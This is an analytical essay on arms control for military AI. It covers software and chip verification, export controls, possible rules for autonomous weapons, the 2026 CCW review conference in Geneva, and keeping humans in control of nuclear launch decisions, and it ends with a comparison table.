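Chemistry is an awkward case because its civilian and military versions are hard to tell apart and industry uses chemicals everywhere, but within armed forces only a few specialised units have chemical weapons. Inspectors can therefore look for them without learning much about the rest of an army. But inspectors could also learn trade secrets, and chemical companies pressed for limits on the inspections.

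Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, with "insurmountable" obstacles to controlling it. This is a serious reason not to take much comfort from the chemical treaty, though they are more confident than their evidence justifies. They left out technologies, such as electricity, that only improve other weapons, and AI as a whole is closer to electricity than to a drone. Only five of their cases fall in the dead zone, and one of those, biotechnology, produced a treaty, although without effective verification. A narrower military use of AI might also be easier to recognise than AI in general. For technologies in the dead zone, they suggest rules on behaviour instead of capabilities, and they accept that states could then respond only after the damage was done.

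### Four ways to check

Scharre and Lamberth discuss the same difficulty in practical terms. A "smart" bomb can look exactly like a "dumb" one, because the difference is in the software. They propose four ways to deal with this, each with a serious weakness.

States could let inspectors examine the software itself. This could reveal a weapon's vulnerabilities to a rival, although future methods might let inspectors test a program without seeing all of it. The worse problem is that the owner can change the software after the inspectors leave, much faster than anyone could build a missile. Continuous monitoring might catch the change, but a routine update on the eve of a war could then look like cheating. Engineers could also fix the permitted functions in hardware, but the armed forces would then be less able to make improvements.

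A second approach is to limit things that outsiders can see, such as size, range or payload. If states feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, whether or not they are autonomous. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles, not just the ones with nuclear warheads. Although such a rule is easier to check, states would find it harder to accept because their armies would have to give up remotely piloted drones that they already value. The approach doesn't work for planning software, which has no physical features to observe.

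States could also regulate behaviour, such as how close an autonomous ship may come to another vessel. Scharre and Lamberth compare this to "no cities" rules for bombers, which isn't an encouraging precedent. Such rules may still be useful in peacetime, when crews have more time and governments have less reason to cheat. But a software update could quickly change how a system behaves, and outsiders can't observe the behaviour of much military AI.

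The fourth approach is to control the chips that AI runs on.

### Chips and export controls

In 2022 AI laboratories were spending heavily on computing power, but Scharre and Lamberth thought it "unclear" whether the research was worth the cost or how long the growth could last. That year, the United States restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. By 2023 they had dropped this doubt and called computing hardware "an especially valuable point of control".

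Scharre and Lamberth point out in their 2023 article that the computing power used to train the leading models grew ten billionfold between 2010 and 2022. As costs rose, only a handful of rich companies could afford the most advanced work, which made access to it easier to control.

Chips are easier to control than software because they are physical and few companies can make the best ones. In the Carnegie Council interview, Scharre compares them to the plutonium and uranium in nuclear weapons. He says that one company in Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, using technology from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, and that all three countries have restricted exports of manufacturing equipment to China. He sees it as an advantage that controls on these chips would not affect 99 per cent of AI applications.

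Restricting access to chips has limits as a form of arms control. Training a large model takes thousands of chips, but running it takes far fewer, and a drone that recognises vehicles may not need a large model at all. The 2023 article cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given standard in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. Trained models can also leak, as Meta's LLaMA did, and an open-source equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared 14 months after the original.

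The 2023 article's proposal is also politically difficult. It would limit China's production of advanced chips while keeping Chinese companies dependent on American technology. This could help the United States enforce an agreement later, but China has not consented to the arrangement, which gives it a strong reason to build its own supply. The proposal resembles the Australia Group's export controls more than the mutual restraint that kept gas out of battle.

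Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, considers how states might check compliance with an agreement on chips. The strongest nuclear inspection systems have no known major failures, but an earlier one focused on sites that governments had declared, and it repeatedly missed secret ones. Baker thinks checks on large-scale AI training could become about as manageable as nuclear checks if engineers first develop affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing their users' data, and governments first set up a limited system that they can expand. The argument covers training in large data centres and doesn't help much with software already installed in a weapon.

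Checking what a model will do is even harder. Fujimoto and Benz wrote in 2026 that efforts to explain the inner workings of neural networks had not produced evidence that experts everywhere would accept. If experts cannot agree on how to interpret a model's inner workings, a foreign inspector is unlikely to resolve the disagreement.

### What the authors recommend

Scharre and Lamberth's recommendations are fairly cautious. They want governments, academics and engineers to discuss how armed forces might use AI and which limits might work, and they want someone to track how fast the technology improves and spreads. They favour export controls at key points in the chip supply chain, but warn that these can push other countries to make their own chips. They also call for patience. The leading powers met to discuss arms control in seventeen different years between 1874 and 1938, with modest results.

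Fujimoto and Benz, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, give AI researchers a larger role. They say diplomats cannot write enforceable rules until someone can define and measure the dangerous capabilities. They want research on verification, on cooperation between adversaries and on how people gradually lose control of military systems. They also propose testing whether computing power predicts risk more closely in military AI than in AI generally. If it does, limits on computing for military systems might be worth checking. They concede it may be too early for formal arms control and suggest starting with measures that build confidence through openness.

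Researchers could help with feasibility by finding better ways to check compliance with a rule. They can do less about desirability, because better checks do not make armed forces want a weapon less. But better checks could make a government more willing to give up a weapon it values, if its main worry is that a rival will cheat.

The paper's choice of precedent is more of a problem. Fujimoto and Benz argue mainly from nuclear weapons because the stakes are comparable, the record is long and AI researchers know the basic ideas. But nuclear technology has few uses, and inspectors who visit a reactor learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces. The Biological Weapons Convention, which they discuss as a challenge to their position, looks closer to AI. Biology is dual-use, research is spread across the world and private companies do much of the work. After decades of negotiation,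 that treaty still has no formal verification system.

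## Narrower rules: autonomous weapons and nuclear command

Of the narrower military uses of AI that states might agree to limit, diplomats have made the most progress on autonomous weapons and nuclear command. The parties to the CCW have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, and in November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The nuclear rule meets most of the conditions better than a rule on autonomous weapons does, but outsiders can hardly check whether states are following either.

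### Four possible rules for autonomous weapons

Near the end of *Army of None*, Scharre weighs four rules that states might adopt:

- a ban on all autonomous weapons
- a ban on those that target people
- "rules of the road" for how autonomous systems behave around another country's forces
- a general principle that human judgment must have a place in decisions to kill

The full ban is the simplest to state, but it would cover weapons that armed forces have had since the 1980s. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, Scharre describes the automatic mode on American warships. Once the crew switches it on, the system finds and shoots down incoming missiles by itself, because people may be too slow to deal with several at once. Armed forces have seldom used such modes in combat, and there have been accidents, as in 2003, when American Patriot batteries shot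 down friendly aircraft. Still, no navy is likely to give up this protection, so a full ban would need an exception for defence from the start, and states would then argue about what counts as defence.

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not affect missile defences. Scharre also argues for more care with people than with missiles, because deciding whether someone holding a rifle is a fighter takes context and judgment, even if a computer might learn to tell a rifle from a rake better than a soldier can. In some places civilians carry rifles as protection against bandits. The weakness of this option is that armies may want such weapons more now than when Scharre's book came out in 2018, since drones in Ukraine hunt individual soldiers as well as tanks.

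Rules of the road might prevent an accident between two navies in peacetime, but they wouldn't keep any weapon out of a war. A principle of human judgment is even easier to accept, and the United States already has one in the Pentagon directive that Scharre helped to write, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A government can agree to that without changing any of its weapons, because it decides for itself what is appropriate.

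Scharre's own position is cautious. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre*, he said he was not arguing that the laws of war needed additions. But he called one argument for a ban, that any permitted use will lead to careless use everywhere, "pretty reasonable and defensible". In the later 80,000 Hours interview, he expects strong competitive pressure to remove humans in some situations and thinks autonomous weapons may be acceptable for certain battlefield tasks. He is firmer about crises. Soldiers told to defend themselves without starting a war will roughly understand, but he isn't sure that an AI system would.

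### Where the line would fall

Autonomy has no dividing line as obvious as the one between using some gas and using none. Scharre compares weapons to cars, which have gained intelligent cruise control, automatic braking and self-parking on the way to driving themselves. A drone can likewise take over navigation, then the search for targets, then the last seconds of the attack. Any of these steps could serve as the limit, so enemies who cannot talk to each other have no obvious reason to settle on the same one.

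The best candidate for a narrower rule is probably "a human must approve each attack". It is short, and soldiers would understand it. But approval could mean studying a target for ten minutes or pressing a button whenever a computer recommends an attack. The enemy can't see the difference, since a drone looks the same whichever way its software is set.

In September 2026 governments agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems, when an expert group working under the CCW adopted a report by consensus. The report describes such a system as weapons and other components, operating together, that can identify, select and engage a target with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari considers the description a mixed success. Earlier drafts covered only components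 that were "functionally integrated" with the weapon. The new wording could cover a loose network in which one sensor spots a target, a program elsewhere checks it and a third machine fires, with different machines taking part each time.

The description also depends on what a system can do, so Sari thinks a sensor might fall under it merely because it could feed information into an attack. On the same reading, a drone with an automatic mode would fall under it even while a pilot was steering. This reading would help with verification, because inspectors could look at what a weapon can do instead of how an army used it. It would also cover many weapons that states already own and do not intend to scrap.

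### What current wars show about military value

Armies have used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). There is much less evidence for the use of fully autonomous weapons. Activists cited in an Associated Press report on ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), say drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflict zones, but not on a large scale. Scharre says that most of the tens of thousands of drones at the front in Ukraine are remotely controlled and don't work together.

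So far, the wars have shown the value of partial autonomy, and the step to full autonomy may be short. Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that can finish the attack alone may still hit its target. Jamming also makes a rule requiring human approval hard to obey, because a pilot who lost the link would have to let the attack fail, much as the British submarine captain had to let the *Bremen* go.

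Scharre expected only isolated uses of autonomous weapons over the following five to ten years, and wider use after 15 or 20. If the activists are right, the isolated uses have already begun. He also quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asking what to do if rivals hand their decisions to machines that decide badly but faster. Expecting the enemy to reply in kind restrained the use of gas, but with autonomous weapons it is a reason to hurry, because the side that waits for human approval may lose.

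Governments would like restraint, but they fear limits that a less scrupulous enemy could exploit. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* reports that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called this a "prisoner's dilemma". The United States has chosen to compete. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* points out that the 2025 US National Security Strategy promises American dominance in autonomous weapons.

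Scharre worries about a "flash war", a danger both sides would share, in which autonomous systems react to each other and escalate faster than anyone can intervene. Trading algorithms, which act within milliseconds, have caused sudden crashes in financial markets. Exchanges now limit these crashes by suspending trading, but Scharre sees no way to call a timeout in a war. The 2022 scheme counts danger to stability as horribleness, and defence ministries may take this form of it most seriously. But the argument still rests on an analogy, whereas gas had already been used in one war before states held it back in the next.

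### The argument over a treaty

Campaigners object mainly on moral grounds. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch says machines "should never be allowed to decide who lives and dies" on a battlefield. Before the November talks, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". Campaigners also say that the weapons can behave unpredictably and kill by mistake. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the Stop Killer Robots coalition, adds that delay is harmful because armies are already using AI to choose targets. Scharre takes seriously another of their worries, that a dictator could turn such weapons on the population. A machine would fire on a crowd when soldiers might refuse, as some did when the Eastern Bloc collapsed.

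The United States, Russia and Israel say that existing humanitarian law is enough. In the 2020 interview, Scharre explains the reasoning that the law already forbids attacks on civilians, so a second law against them adds nothing, and that armies should use machines if they someday make fewer mistakes than soldiers. The Red Cross says the law does not deal well enough with the particular risks of autonomous weapons. The record on land mines also counts against the three states' view, since many armies ignored the rules on laying mines.

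The objecting states are right that much of what people fear is already illegal. But their argument doesn't address Coyle's complaint, which is about who makes the decision and would still apply if the machine chose correctly. Her complaint may be harder to turn into a stigma than the case against gas, because people found gas injuries especially horrible, whereas an explosive does the same damage whether a person or a program aimed it.

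### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026 with rival proposals. Løvold reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol, both in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chosen to chair one of the conference's main committees, suggested 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The United States proposed five years of talks on a non-binding agreement. Britain, France and Germany wanted negotiations that left the legal status open.

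Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots published its count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A Reuters report, carried by The Straits Times as *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), put the number at about 100. On either count, a large majority of the convention's 128 parties supported binding rules, but any one party can block a decision.

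*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the most detailed account of what happened next. Løvold works for Lex International, which advocates a treaty, and much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors. By Thursday evening, delegates had put square brackets, which mark disagreement, around every operative part of the proposal for a binding protocol by 2028. On Friday someone suggested a "framework protocol", but nobody seemed to know what that was. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text included the phrase "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, both were gone, and states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead.

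Accounts differ on who was responsible for the weaker text. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes it to the United States, Russia and Israel. Løvold names Russia and the United States in his headline, but in his account the last objections came from Russia, whose delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. According to an AFP report, The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, confirmed only that "some countries" had rejected the word "negotiate". These accounts are compatible, since all three countries opposed binding rules before the conference and Russia seems to have held out longest over the final wording.

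The mandate commits states to two years of talks, ending in 2028, on an instrument that may or may not be binding. According to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025), experts working under the previous mandate had to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". States have now moved from listing what an agreement might contain to drafting one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though she allowed that people might see the glass as half empty. The new mandate is some progress since the last review conference, in December 2021, which agreed only to continue discussions (Al Arabiya, *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate 'killer robots'*, 2021). But the new talks also need consensus, so any party can still prevent a binding result.

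Scharre and Lamberth criticise consensus bodies, and the conference shows why. All 128 parties must agree, so the government that most wants to keep a weapon can set the terms for everyone else. Campaigners now talk of negotiating the treaty in another forum, as supporters of the mine and cluster munition bans did, and this would probably produce a stronger text. But Russia and the United States blocked binding rules because they want a free hand with these weapons, and a different forum wouldn't change that. If they stayed out of the treaty, its members would face rivals not bound by its limits and would have little reason to expect the same restraint in return.

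### Human control of nuclear weapons

At a meeting in Peru in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should not make the decision to use nuclear weapons. This rule requires governments to give up very little. AI could still help to track mobile missile launchers or check a warning of attack, and Scharre thinks both uses could be legitimate. He also suggests training a system to argue that an alarm is false, so that officers look for a faulty sensor or a training tape before they believe the alarm.

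The case for keeping a person in nuclear command comes partly from an incident in September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker near Moscow, saw a new satellite system report five American missiles on their way. He didn't trust the system, he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and the ground radars had detected nothing. He put the chance of a real attack at about even, but he told his superiors it was a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

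Scharre concedes that an AI system might reason as Petrov did, but nobody could know how reliably, because there are no records of a surprise nuclear attack to train it on and no realistic way to test it. Bad data is another danger. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a computer system to estimate the likelihood of an American attack, and KGB officers fed it worthless reports because their superiors rewarded them for submitting anything.

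The rule is also fairly easy to obey because governments already keep nuclear weapons under tight central control, much as they kept gas in depots during the Second World War. Only a few states need to agree to it. Britain and France have made similar statements, and Scharre would next like one from all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which would require adding Russia.

The wording is less clear than it looks. If a computer estimates that an attack is 70 per cent likely and a president has a few minutes to act, the president is formally in control but may do little more than confirm the computer's finding. Scharre wants the governments to spell out what the rule permits. Checking compliance would be even harder, because the evidence is in software and secret procedures that no country will let a rival inspect.

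Scharre responds that verification may not matter much here. He says the United States would keep humans in charge whatever its rivals did, because automating a nuclear launch is unwise in itself. He compares this to biological weapons, which the United States gave up even though others might cheat. His argument is plausible for a country that expects its leaders and submarines to survive a first strike. A country that doubts it could retaliate has more reason to automate, so it may be less likely to follow the rule. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter to make sure it could retaliate.

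The agreement has no treaty or inspections behind it, Biden has left office, and diplomacy since 2024 has done little to strengthen it. In late 2025 a UN General Assembly committee approved a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Opposing the resolution does not mean supporting automated launches, and the United States had already promised human control as a matter of policy. But in 2026 both the United States and China declined to sign an international declaration on military AI, so neither looks eager to build on what their presidents agreed.

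### The four cases compared

In the table, "good" means that a condition favours restraint and "poor" means that it works against restraint. The scores are rough judgments, and Scharre and Lamberth did not make them. Adding them up would be a mistake because a single condition can outweigh the rest, as military value has for nuclear disarmament. The gas column refers to the powers that could retaliate in the Second World War.

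| Condition | Gas | AI as a whole | Autonomous weapons | AI deciding on nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Military value** | Mixed: useful in a surprise attack, less so in a long war | Poor: helps with almost every military task | Poor: faster, and harder to jam | Good: states lose little by keeping a human in charge |
| **Horribleness** | Good: an old aversion to poison | Poor: many uses are dull | Mixed: a moral objection, but ordinary wounds | Good: one error could start a nuclear war |
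| **Reciprocity** | Good: the enemy could reply at once | Poor: a rival's use encourages adoption | Poor: a rival's speed is a reason to hurry | Mixed: threats add little, but self-interest may be enough |
| **Clear rule** | Good: "no gas" | Poor: no shared definition | Poor: autonomy is a matter of degree | Mixed: simple wording, but AI advice blurs it |
| **Ability to obey** | Good: stocks stayed in depots | Poor: AI runs through ordinary civilian systems | Mixed: armies can require approval, but jamming makes it costly | Good: tight central control already exists |
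| **Verification** | Good: troops know when they are under gas attack | Poor: software is hidden and easy to change | Poor: the drone looks the same either way | Poor: the evidence is in secret systems |
| **Number of states** | Good: a few powers held the large stocks | Poor: the technology is spreading everywhere | Poor: many users, and 128 vetoes in the CCW | Good: nine nuclear powers |
| **Precedent and time** | Good: earlier bans and the experience of 1915–18 | Poor: no earlier ban, and armies are adopting it | Mixed: bans on mines and lasers, but use is growing | Mixed: a statement in 2024, with little built on it |
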